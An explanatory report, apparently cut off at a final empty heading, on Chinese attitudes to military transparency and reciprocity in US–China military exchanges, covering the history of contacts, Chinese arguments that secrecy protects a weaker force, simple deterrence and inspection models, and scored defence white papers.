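# Chinese attitudes to military transparency and reciprocity in US–China military exchanges

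## What is the dispute over military transparency about?

Military transparency is a state's disclosure of information about its armed forces to other states. The United States and China have argued about it since the mid-1990s, when China was expanding its military position in disputed parts of the South China Sea and using ballistic missile tests to intimidate Taiwan. American officials say the Chinese armed forces show and explain too little. Chinese officers answer that a weaker military should not have to expose itself to a stronger one. The two militaries have continued, with interruptions, to exchange visits, hold talks and set up hotlines, and in most of these contacts they have disagreed about what information each owes the other.

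### The terms

Writers on arms control often use the word "transparency" but seldom define it, as Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010) pointed out in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*. Writing at the Pentagon's National Defense University, they defined a state as transparent when it provides enough information about its forces and policies for others to judge whether those forces fit its professed goals.

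Military transparency involves information about both capabilities and intentions. Transparency of capabilities means disclosing the numbers, types, locations, performance and budgets of a country's forces. Chinese officers did this in 2011 when they let American visitors see a Yuan-class submarine and a short-range ballistic missile. Transparency of intentions means disclosing what forces are for, through doctrine, policy and pledges such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A foreign planner can learn something from that promise about when China would use nuclear weapons, but not how many warheads it has. Chinese officials hold that intentions matter more. Kiselycznyk and Saunders report that these officials claim to be completely transparent about China's peaceful intentions.

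A state can reveal a military capability while hiding its purpose. In January 2007, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes all of China's military services, carried out its first successful test of an anti-satellite weapon. The Foreign Ministry kept silent about the test for 12 days. Foreign governments learned that China had the weapon but had to infer its purpose.

Reciprocity means the return of access or information of comparable value, but what counts as comparable is disputed. In 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen asked to see China's National Command Center. The PLA refused and took him instead to an air defence command centre in the Beijing Military Region. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for Congress, lists that visit among the cases of "unprecedented access", because no foreigner had been there before. Kan also quotes Larry Wortzel, a former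 US Army attaché in Beijing, who told Congress in 2000 that Cohen had seen "a hollow shell of a local headquarters", not the equivalent of the American command centre that Chinese leaders had toured. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the first compares the visit with what China had shown before and the second with what the Americans had shown.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, an advance notice or a visit, meant to reduce the fear of attack or accident without cutting arms. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed an agreement for a telephone link in February 2008, and that May the American commander in the Pacific used it to discuss relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. Ten months later Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use the line. A hotline discloses almost nothing about either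 side's forces, so a government can accept this kind of measure and still refuse transparency.

### The institutions

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission. The party leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the commission, and its vice chairmen outrank the defence minister. The minister has no operational command of forces and works mainly on foreign contacts, so he is not the equivalent of the American secretary of defense, despite the similar title. A secretary who wants to talk to somebody with authority over Chinese troops has to meet a vice chairman. This report also refers to the Second Artillery, China's strategic missile force, which China renamed the Rocket Force at the end of 2015.

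The Pentagon, the US defence department, runs the contacts on the American side. Its officials have called it the Department of War since September 2025, though Congress had not yet put the new name into law by June 2026, according to *Fair winds, INDOPACOM* (Simkins, 2026). Pacific Command, based in Hawaii, holds many of the meetings. It was called Indo-Pacific Command between May 2018 and June 2026, and a Department of War notice describes its area as running from the waters off the American west coast to the western border of India. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), based in Nebraska, commands American nuclear forces and is the closest American counterpart to the Chinese missile force.

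Congress has more influence over US–China military relations than a foreign reader might expect. It wrote the ban on arms sales to China into law after 1989. Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 limits what the PLA may see, and Congress also requires a yearly public report on Chinese military power. Presidents notify Congress of major arms sales to Taiwan, which is why Chinese protests often follow these notices by a day or a week.

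### From arms sales to rivalry

The US–China military relationship began as a partnership against the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Harold Brown visited Beijing in January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and President Reagan lifted the ban on arms sales to China the following year. Finkelstein (2010), in *The Military Dimensions of U.S. – China Security Cooperation*, describes a programme of visits by senior officials, transfers of weapons and technology, and "functional exchanges", in which American officers showed Chinese officers how a modern military handles logistics, maintenance, training and officer education.

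China paid the United States $22 million for help modernising its artillery ammunition factories, $8 million for torpedoes, $62 million for radars that locate enemy guns and more than $500 million for work on its fighter jets. It also bought 24 helicopters directly from Sikorsky. Chinese soldiers trained on the radars at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. Finkelstein thinks the transfers probably did little for the PLA's fighting strength and mattered mostly as a signal to Moscow.

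The Chinese government's killing of protesters in June 1989 ended the partnership. Washington suspended military contacts and arms sales, and in 1992 it closed the remaining programmes and sent the Chinese equipment back. But the two sides already had less reason to cooperate before the killings. The Soviet threat was fading, and Chinese sales of anti-ship missiles to Iran and of intermediate-range ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia had alarmed the Pentagon. Reciprocity caused more trouble once the two militaries no longer had the same enemy, because each had to consider how the other might use what it learned.

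President Clinton renewed contacts in the autumn of 1993. They grew unevenly over the next two decades, through a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96, the mistaken NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a collision in April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane, after which the PLA detained the American crew of 24 for 11 days. Regular defence talks started in 1997 and continued through the later crises. In 2014 the Chinese navy joined the American-led RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii for the first time, and that November the two governments issued two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. Kan nevertheless judged at the end of 2014 that the relationship had never regained the closeness of the 1980s.

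Rivalry between the two countries has shaped their military exchanges since then. Beijing broke off military channels in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore them, but few contacts followed, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet the American side. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) counted this as the first breakdown in a year.

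Contact was rising again in late 2026. In late summer, General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait, met in Canada with Admiral Samuel Paparo of Pacific Command, ending a two-year freeze in talks at that level. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 encounter rules over the year, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-media outlet.

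After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Beijing disclosed that the two militaries were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. It was still incomplete at the start of December, and disagreements among American officials had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). There is also talk of Paparo visiting China, though Beijing has not confirmed the trip. It would be the first by a head of his command since 2015, according to 聯合新聞網's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026), a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group.

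### What each side wants, and what it complains of

In a 2008 report to Congress, the Pentagon said its aims for military contacts with China were to lower the risk of miscalculation, make American resolve clear, learn more about Chinese capabilities and intentions, and encourage China to be more transparent about both.

Transparency does not appear among the aims that Chinese officials state. In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), the defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi spoke of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, improving communication and managing differences. He also wanted to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, an aim the United States shares.

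A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarises, called the American and Chinese approaches to military exchanges "diametrically opposed". American officers start with low-level contact and hope to build mutual understanding and then reach strategic agreement. Chinese officers want strategic agreement first and specific activities afterwards. This difference seems to have lasted. Pacific Command described the November 2026 talks in Shanghai as discussions between operators about unsafe encounters, while the Chinese navy said they were meant to carry out the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state".

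Chen Zhou, the PLA researcher who coordinated several of China's defence white papers, applied this order to transparency in 2011. He said that Western militaries treat transparency as the premise for trust, whereas the PLA sees trust as the requirement for transparency. If both sides hold to these positions, the Americans will wait to be shown something before they trust the Chinese, and the Chinese will wait for that trust before they show it.

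One American complaint is that the United States shows China more of its military than it gets to see of China's. Randy Schriver, who had handled China policy at the Pentagon under Clinton, said in 2000 that the United States had "failed miserably" to gain insight into the PLA's modernisation and had obtained neither the access it expected nor reciprocity. *Going Nowhere Slowly* (Hooper, 2006) similarly concluded that military engagement from 1994 to 2001 missed its stated objectives and had little or no influence on the Chinese policies that Washington disliked. Defenders of the exchanges judge them by a lower standard. Two former attachés, Kenneth Allen and Eric McVadon, argued in 1999 that the US military learns something about the PLA from every visit, and other supporters say that nobody should expect China to be as open as an ally.

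The other part is that secrecy forces the Americans to guess, and to assume the worst. Richard Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in June 2007 that without an adequate explanation of China's fast-growing forces his department was left "having to assume the most dangerous intent a capability offers". Guessing is hard because very different motives could lead to the same secrecy. *Why Isn't China's Military More Transparent?*, an opinion piece published in The Diplomat in February 2014, considered several explanations: an officer corps that acts on its own, fear that foreigners would exploit what they learned, a doctrine that depends on surprise, or weapons and troops less capable than they appear. The writer leaned towards the last but admitted that nobody outside could know. A planner who believed that China was relying on surprise would prepare for a very different war from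 one who believed that it was hiding weakness.

Chinese officers complain that the United States asks a weaker force to meet the standards of a stronger one. The United States also sells arms to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and sends reconnaissance ships and aircraft along China's coast. The PLA calls the arms sales, the reconnaissance and Section 1201 "obstacles" to better relations, and it has repeatedly suspended exchanges over the arms sales. At maritime safety talks in October 2010, Chinese officers rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident, arguing that the American operations would be to blame for any risk. The 1999 study saw some sense in Chinese reticence. The PLA suspected that the Americans used the contacts for deterrence, intelligence and influence, and on that view it would be "ludicrous" to reveal its strengths and weaknesses.

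Much of the detailed record in English comes from Americans and is slanted. Kan, for instance, presents the PLA's "antagonistic attitude" as a plain fact. Even allowing for that, the two complaints do not really contradict each other. American officers may have shown more than they have seen, and equal disclosure may also harm China more. More tours of better Chinese units would partly address the American complaint but worsen the Chinese one. Ending arms sales to Taiwan would remove a Chinese objection without giving the Pentagon any information about Chinese missiles.

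The same questions now come up in AI, where neither government has much practice. Some proposals would have China host foreign evaluators of its AI systems, and others would bring Chinese experts into American AI laboratories. As in a military visit, the host would decide what to show, and the guest would wonder what else there was to see. But companies build most AI systems, and a visitor who copied a model would leave with the system itself, which can't happen with a submarine. Does the record of military exchanges help predict how such visits would go?

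## Why would openness favour the stronger side?

Chinese writers on military transparency argue that a strong state discourages attack by displaying its forces, while a weak state that does the same shows a stronger enemy what to hit. Most add that strong states wrote the rules of transparency, that trust has to come before disclosure, and that a country's intentions matter more than its numbers. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and even the best of them justifies less secrecy than Chinese writers want it to justify.

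### Who makes the argument

Teng Jianqun made a short version of this argument in *Strategic Transparency* (Teng 2012), an article for Beijing Review, a state-run English-language weekly. Teng was then a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. Lieutenant Colonel Lu Yin of the PLA's National Defense University made a longer case at a conference in Berlin that June. Lu's paper, *Military Transparency involving China and the United States* (Lu 2012), also surveyed what each country already discloses.

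Most of the military reasoning comes from two nuclear specialists, Li Bin and Wu Riqiang. Li is a physicist at Tsinghua University. He once ran the arms control division of a Chinese nuclear weapons institute and joined China's delegation to the test-ban negotiations in 1996, according to a biographical note in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. Wu was at Renmin University in Beijing when he published a detailed account of how China deters with few weapons.

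None of the four speaks for the Chinese government. Lu's subtitle presents the paper as one officer's perception. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) complained that foreign experts keep mistaking PLA officers' publications for policy rather than personal opinion. Of the claims above, the one about intentions has the clearest official backing. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in Nuclear Forces, Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons, and Nuclear Strategy/Doctrine*, when the United States criticised China's secrecy around 2021, China replied that its nuclear strategy and intentions were more transparent and predictable, and cited its no-first-use pledge.

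### The premises

Teng rejects a single standard of transparency for strong and weak countries. He wrote in *Beijing Review* that a strong country's display of its capabilities "produces an effect of strategic deterrence", whereas a weak country that exposes its limited resources becomes more vulnerable. He illustrated the point with a story from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The minister Zhuge Liang cannot defend his empty fortress, so he makes a powerful enemy believe that it is full of traps.

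Zhu Mingquan and Bo Yan had argued much the same in a workshop paper, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003). They held that weaker states need ambiguity to create doubt in stronger rivals' minds. They added that a state may keep its capabilities secret, but if it lies, it ruins its reputation and harms its own interests.

Lu also objects to who made the rules. The League of Nations covenant of 1919 asked members to exchange full and frank information about their armaments, and the United States has led most arms control treaties since. In April 1991 it pressed the UN Security Council to authorise inspections of Iraq's weapons. Lu concludes that strong countries use transparency to contain weaker ones and potential opponents. Iraq is a fair example, but knowing who wrote a rule is not enough to tell whom it harms. The United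 States also had to give the Soviet Union the coordinates of its own missile sites.

Lu agrees with Chen Zhou that trust has to come before transparency, and cites the Cold War as evidence. Serious negotiation on confidence-building began only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, moved into a European forum in 1973, and in 1992 produced the Vienna Document, which provided for information exchanges and inspections. Lu concludes that trust came before transparency, since talks came before treaties. This doesn't follow, because Lu concedes that the two blocs started talking out of mistrust and fear of a misjudgement. They shared an interest in avoiding war, which is a much weaker condition than trust, and the European record suggests that this is enough for adversaries to start disclosing information.

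China made its no-first-use pledge right after its first nuclear test in 1964, and Teng argues that the pledge makes the number and location of its weapons unimportant. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, lists two traditional Chinese views: that intentions matter more than capabilities, and that a small nuclear force needs more secrecy. He explains that American analysts measure a threat by capability and intention together. They have some reason to, since a government can drop a pledge in a day but needs years to build a missile force.

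Chinese planners show the same caution about the United States. Li reports that they worry American missile defences could stop the missiles China would fire in retaliation, and that China might deploy more missiles in response. They are judging American capability, and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom The Strategist cites, says the missile shield undermines Chinese confidence in American assurances. It is hard to see why Washington should rely on Chinese assurances if American ones aren't enough for Beijing.

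Teng and Lu also both appeal to culture and history, citing Taoist humility, Sun Tzu on deception, Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile, and a century of foreign invasion. These may help explain why the argument appeals to Chinese readers, but other countries have reasoned the same way without them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses.

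### Twenty launchers and four hundred

Exposure could endanger a small force. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 20 missile launchers and an attacker destroys 90% of those it locates. If the attacker locates half of them, it destroys nine and 11 survive. If it locates 95%, or 19, it destroys about 17 and about three survive. At this 90% rate, the number of survivors is N × (1 − 0.9f), where N is the size of the force and f is the share located.

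| Size of force | Survivors if attacker locates half | Survivors if attacker locates 95% | Survivors if attacker locates all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers | 11 | about 3 | 2 |
| 400 launchers | 220 | 58 | 40 |

If an attacker goes from locating half of a force's launchers to locating 95%, the number that survive falls by roughly three quarters, whether the force has 20 launchers or 400. The smaller force is left with three missiles, which missile defences might stop, while the larger has 58, which would be harder to stop. If the attacker locates every launcher and each strike independently has a 90% chance of success, it has a 12% chance of destroying all 20 but practically no chance of destroying all 400. The Chinese argument is therefore right that equal disclosure of locations does more harm to the smaller force.

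China's position in the early 2010s was closer to the first row. Wu lists four ways to guarantee retaliation: build a very large arsenal, keep a quiet missile submarine on patrol at all times, launch silo missiles on warning of an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. He judged China could do none of them. It had roughly 240 nuclear weapons and noisy submarines, and in peacetime it kept its mobile missiles in garrisons or tunnels, with most warheads stored elsewhere. China relied instead on what he calls first-strike uncertainty, the chance that an attacker would suffer retaliation after striking first. In his account of the Chinese view, revealing the silos would reduce that chance.

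Concealment can work very well. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Wu found no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. He cautions against reading too much into this, because American intelligence watches China's nuclear forces much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's forces before the war.

It's less clear that a country should hide its total. An attacker can't use the total to aim, but it affects the attacker's confidence. An attacker that has found 19 launchers, and can't tell whether 20 or 40 exist, has to allow for 23 survivors instead of three. A credible announcement of 20 would remove that worry. Teng presumably had something like this in mind when he wrote that publicity would "undoubtedly invalidate" China's minimal deterrent. But a credible announcement of 40 would strengthen deterrence,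 because the attacker would learn that it had missed 21. Hiding the total helps a country whose force is smaller than its rivals fear. It matters much less to a country with 400 launchers, since an attacker that had found 380 could expect 38 of those to survive, before counting any it had missed.

Around 2010 Britain said that it had 225 nuclear weapons, and France had said that it had no more than 300, according to Pacific Forum (2019). These arsenals were about the size of China's, and neither government seems to have lost its deterrent by giving a figure. But each keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea, and a warhead count doesn't help anyone find it. Teng could fairly have answered in 2012 that China had no such safeguard. That answer gets weaker as China's arsenal grows, and The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions are Worrying the World* reports that it has grown rapidly. Still,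 China is not unusual in withholding a figure, since only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever declared their stockpiles, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

The launcher example gives even less support to secrecy about budgets. A spending total doesn't reveal where launchers are, although a detailed budget might expose a tunnel or a secret aircraft. Teng says that China's defence budget passes openly through the legislature and averages about 1.5% of GDP, and he doesn't defend secrecy about it. Foreign governments doubt such figures, and the need to protect launchers gives China little reason to withhold accounts that might resolve those doubts.

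Whether disclosing doctrine helps an attacker depends on how detailed the disclosure is. Operating procedures can reveal targets, while a pledge not to strike first does not. Wu describes Chinese missiles that leave underground facilities on warning, hide, and then drive to launch sites surveyed in advance. An enemy who knew all those sites could keep missiles it had failed to destroy from launching.

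### What others read into silence

A well-known result in economics suggests that secrecy about strength should fail. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller with private information about quality will end up revealing it. According to Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, this requires that buyers know the seller has the information and that disclosure costs nothing. Buyers must also be able to verify what the seller discloses.

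CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how buyers come to read silence as the worst news. The seller with the best news reveals it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has something worse, so the seller with the second-best news reveals it too. The same reasoning then applies to each remaining seller.

Applied to missiles, this reasoning seems to put weaker countries at a disadvantage. If three countries have 400, 100 and 20 launchers and all want to look strong, the first will show its 400. Observers will then conclude that any country that stays silent has at most 100, so the second will show its 100. Observers can then infer that the third has only 20, even if it stays silent.

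The chain breaks if disclosure harms the country that discloses. To prove that it has 100 launchers, the second country has to let somebody count them, and whoever counts them may learn where they are. If it refuses for that reason, observers can't tell it apart from the country with 20. Chinese writers can therefore accept the economic argument and still defend secrecy about launchers. That defence doesn't cover information that would do little harm if released. If a government refuses to explain its spending categories, for instance, foreigners have better grounds for suspicion.

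A second difficulty is that the seller in the standard example knows what buyers want to hear, whereas a government faces several audiences with opposite concerns. It wants a potential attacker to think its forces are strong and its neighbours to think they are modest. As the blog's title suggests, silence may be safest when the speaker is unsure what the audience prefers.

Foreigners have taken China's silence as a sign of either hidden weakness or hidden strength. The opinion writer in The Diplomat in February 2014 leaned towards weakness. In a speech on the website of the Australian Embassy in Washington, the speaker inferred from China's lack of transparency that its real defence spending was probably much higher than the official figure.

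Outsiders' guesses about the size of China's nuclear arsenal can be far off. Wu complained that a Georgetown professor and a Russian general had credited China with thousands of warheads. He calculated that the material available, about 1.8 tonnes of weapons plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, was enough for 450 to 640 warheads, at 4 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium each. The range falls to 200 to 300 if China holds half in reserve. In a later chapter for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Wu acknowledged that China's low transparency had contributed to such errors, and that foreign scholars who made them then opposed further cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

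### Inspection and vulnerability

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, explain why proof can be so expensive. In their model one state may arm in secret. The other can attack it, arm in response, or offer concessions in return for a promise not to arm. The first state keeps the promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the net gain from cheating. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, W is what the state can expect to get once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is what the state stands to lose. S is the surplus that the deal creates, τ is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. Detection ends the deal, and so does success, because everyone can then see the new weapons. If the chance of success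 is 10% and the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded is 50%, cheating ends the deal 55% of the time.

Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The more they learn, the better their own government would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by breaking the deal and using the information than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

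This problem is worse for closed states. Inspectors find few additional secrets where the press is free and private firms own the sites, but where the government controls the news and the military runs the sites, a visit can expose corruption, dissent or the poor condition of other weapons. China is much closer to the second case than the United States is, so it may lose more from an identical inspection even if the two militaries are equally strong.

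Secrecy did not protect Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had real grounds to fear that Washington would use the most intrusive inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it obstructed them. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but presumed they existed because Iraq was good at concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003.

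Openness can endanger any state that allows inspection, including a strong one such as Britain in the 1920s, and Coe and Vaynman do not claim that it always helps the stronger side. But a stronger state can usually do more with what it learns. The United States would have the means to destroy a Chinese launcher it located, whereas China could do much less about the rest of the American arsenal after learning where one silo was.

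### Deterrence through doubt

Kurt Campbell, a former assistant secretary of state for East Asia, said in a January 2014 talk that the United States and China disagree about how deterrence works (Gertz 2014, *Inside the Ring*). He described the American concept as "shock and awe", in which a country shows its strength to dissuade an opponent. He said the Chinese want the opponent to be uncertain about what they have and how they would use it. He also thought that the PLA regarded the American military as the "gold standard" and did not want to reveal its own limitations.

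Wu similarly writes that American planners treat uncertainty as an enemy and build more weapons to cope with it, while for China it is an ally that lets a smaller arsenal suffice. This may be partly because the United States has to reassure allies as well as deter adversaries. Wu cites the former British defence secretary Denis Healey, who said that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. Li notes that China does not need a large arsenal to reassure allies.

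The contrast has limits, because strong countries hide things too. Teng mentions the F-117 stealth fighter, which the United States developed in secret and later used against Panama and Iraq. More recently, the Hudson Institute's *The Realistic Path to Deterring China* urged the American military to invest in surprise and reduce Chinese confidence.

Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984 and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation far from assured. China apparently thought that a low probability of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, and its adversaries' assumptions helped somewhat. In his earlier article, Wu observed that foreign governments probably assumed that any deployed Chinese missile was ready to fire, although a new nuclear force needs years before it can launch on its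 own.

Richard Lawless said Chinese secrecy forced the Pentagon into worst-case thinking, which might sound like success to a Chinese planner. Zhuge Liang's trick also depends on an enemy who assumes the worst. But an enemy who fears a trap may come back with a larger army. Similarly, American planners who overestimate China's forces can buy more weapons, leaving China to face the stronger opponent its secrecy was supposed to keep away.

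Uncertainty about China's military strength can also backfire in a crisis. A Hudson Institute commentary on a Chinese defence white paper argued that the PLA has to look formidable while making accurate assessment impossible, and that this greatly increases the risk of miscalculation. In November 2021 Campbell, by then a White House official, said President Biden had sought a dialogue with Xi about transparency and open channels to avoid an unintended clash (Washington Times, 2021). The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that ambiguity might help China against the United States but could damage its relations with Asian neighbours, some of which could use their civilian nuclear industries to build weapons of their own.

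The usual Chinese answer is that disclosure would not stop Americans from assuming the worst. According to a commentary in The Diplomat on Chinese scholars' reasons for secrecy, the United States would distrust even a completely transparent China, and Russia invaded Georgia and annexed Crimea despite being more open than China about its military. The Russian example is a good reason not to mistake openness for peaceful intent, but it does little to justify withholding a warhead count, since publishing one would at least rule out some of the wilder estimates.

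A better answer is to disclose in stages, starting with information that would do little military harm if revealed. A discussion paper at Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that China could tie each step to a particular treaty. It considers plants that make nuclear material, the material itself and the warheads. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning favours starting with the plants, because they are large and few and checking them exposes much less than searching military bases for warheads. Inspectors could learn how much plutonium China was producing without learning where it kept its missiles.

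## Has China become more open as its forces have grown?

If China hides its forces because they are weak, it should hide less as they get stronger. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, drew this prediction from the Chinese argument for secrecy, and thought officials were already becoming more willing to be open. The prediction hasn't held up well. The Chinese government did publish more about its armed forces in the decade to 2008, and it has since displayed more of its new weapons. But during the fastest growth of its nuclear arsenal, it has given no warhead count, let its series of defence white papers lapse and stopped reporting its plutonium holdings.

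### Scoring the white papers

A defence white paper is a government's public account of its security policy, goals and forces. China published its first in 1998, partly to calm neighbours who saw it as a threat. Chinese officials later said that China had become more open, but neither they nor their American critics had a way to measure openness.

In their 2010 study, Kiselycznyk and Saunders rated defence white papers in 19 categories, adapted from a standard format that Choi Kang, a South Korean defence analyst, had proposed for Asian white papers in 1996. In most categories, a paper rates "none" if it gives no relevant information, "low" if it only lists things, "medium" if it describes them and "high" if it also analyses them. For weapons, the rating depends on how specific the paper is. A paper that mentions fighters in general rates low, one that names the F-16 rates medium, and one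 that gives the number of F-16s rates high.

Two raters separately scored China's six defence white papers from 1998 to 2008 and 13 from other Asia-Pacific governments. They settled disagreements by reading the criteria strictly. China's 2008 edition, published in January 2009, scored well on policy but poorly on forces.

| Part of the white paper | China's 2008 rating | What the raters found |
|---|---|---|
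| Security environment | Mostly medium | Detail on Taiwan, little on other internal trends |
| National security goals | Medium | Most goals listed without priorities |
| General defence policy | Medium to high | Doctrine explained, but not how the services would fight together |
| Major areas of concern | Low to medium | No mention of the 2008 attacks and unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang |
| Current forces | Mostly low | No total for PLA personnel, no named weapons |
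| Budget and purchases | Among the least open parts | No separate figures for weapons purchases and research |
| International activity | Among the best in the region | Full lists of exchanges, exercises and peacekeeping missions |

Kiselycznyk and Saunders called the rise in China's ratings over the six editions "gradual but modest". Ratings for defence policy rose steadily, while those for exchanges and command structure each moved up a level and stayed there. Ratings for force structure, weapons and internal security stayed low throughout.

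Later editions also dropped some information. The 2008 edition was the first without a figure for the size of the PLA, and it left out a chart of the command structure that had appeared in 2006. The 2002 edition described the air force's organisation in detail, but later ones did not. The drafters may have thought of each edition as an update to the previous ones, but Chen Zhou, who coordinated the drafting, did not make clear whether the old figures still applied.

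China scored about as well as India and most of South-East Asia, and well below Japan and South Korea. The comparison is rough because the raters ignored all other official documents. Australia scored lower than Kiselycznyk and Saunders thought it deserved because it publishes its budget and weapons plans separately. China published no separate documents on its budget or force structure, so counting every official document would probably have put it further behind.

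The neighbours' scores count against the Chinese argument. Indonesia and the Philippines were weaker than China but generally more open. Taiwan was also more open, although it is much weaker than China and has more reason than most to fear an attack. Weak countries can evidently publish a good deal about their forces. But a government can score well on most of these categories without revealing anything an attacker could target, so the scores provide little evidence about whether a weak country can safely disclose the positions of its missiles.

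### Papers, budgets and parades since 2008

After those six editions, China published only four more in the following decade. The tenth appeared on 24 July 2019 (Liu and Leng, *China will never seek hegemony*, Global Times, 2019). The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019) that its nuclear passages largely repeated the language of 2015. In November 2025 the Chinese government still counted ten editions.

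China issued a white paper on national security in May 2025. *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as the first official policy document on security and defence since the 2019 paper. Japan publishes a defence white paper every year, and the 2026 edition runs to 600 pages, according to *China rejects Japan's defense white paper* (Gokce 2026). A gap of more than six years is hard to describe as progress. China's later editions may have been more informative than the earlier ones, but nobody seems to have applied the 2010 scoring method to them.

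Budget reporting has been steadier. China has sent the United Nations an annual report on its military spending since 2007, and its government cites these reports as evidence of openness about the size, structure and purpose of the budget. The 2008 white paper used that year's UN submission to divide spending between active and reserve forces for the first time. But up to then no edition of the white paper had given a budget for each service or a projection of future spending, and the official total left out purchases of foreign weapons. Outsiders could see that spending was rising but learned little about what the money bought. TRT World's *China eyes high-tech army, says US undermines global stability* (2019) reports a planned increase of 7.5% for 2019.

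The defence ministry also set up an information office, which held a press conference to launch the 2008 white paper. Its spokesmen answer foreign criticism in public. When Japan published its 2026 white paper, for example, Chen Xi accused Tokyo of false narratives and of exaggerating a Chinese threat. Such statements help foreigners understand what Beijing objects to, but they don't replace figures on Chinese forces.

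Parades reveal more about the weapons themselves. China displayed 52 new weapons systems in Beijing on 1 October 2009, and the defence ministry presented the event as a step towards transparency. But Li Daguang of the PLA's National Defense University said that "parades are not actual war" and pointed out that many of the weapons had not yet been proven in combat.

At its September 2025 parade, China showed several nuclear systems for the first time. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, lists among them a launcher for a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, and a ballistic missile that bombers can carry. One vehicle was labelled DF-31BJ. According to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026), the J probably stands for *jing* ("well"), a word the PLA uses for missile silos.

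So an attentive viewer could learn that China has a silo-based version of the missile, but not how many missiles it has. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues 2026) lists question marks for DF-61 launchers and warheads in its table of estimates by missile type.

### The official position in November 2025

On 27 November 2025, China issued its first arms control white paper in 20 years, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The paper states that nuclear transparency should build trust, take account of each country's security, and be voluntary. It adds that openness about intentions and policies, such as the no-first-use pledge, has the most practical value at present.

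The white paper's nuclear section doesn't give the number of warheads, missiles or launchers. The government says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires, but doesn't explain how it works out that level or why the level has risen. It says it is improving early warning, rapid response and the ability of its missiles to get through defences. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but said it gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for the build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought more detailed transparency had never been likely.

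The grounds for secrecy have also shifted. The older argument was based on weakness, so it would no longer apply if the country became strong. The 2025 passage is based on national conditions and voluntary choice, which a government can invoke however strong it becomes.

### Counting warheads from outside

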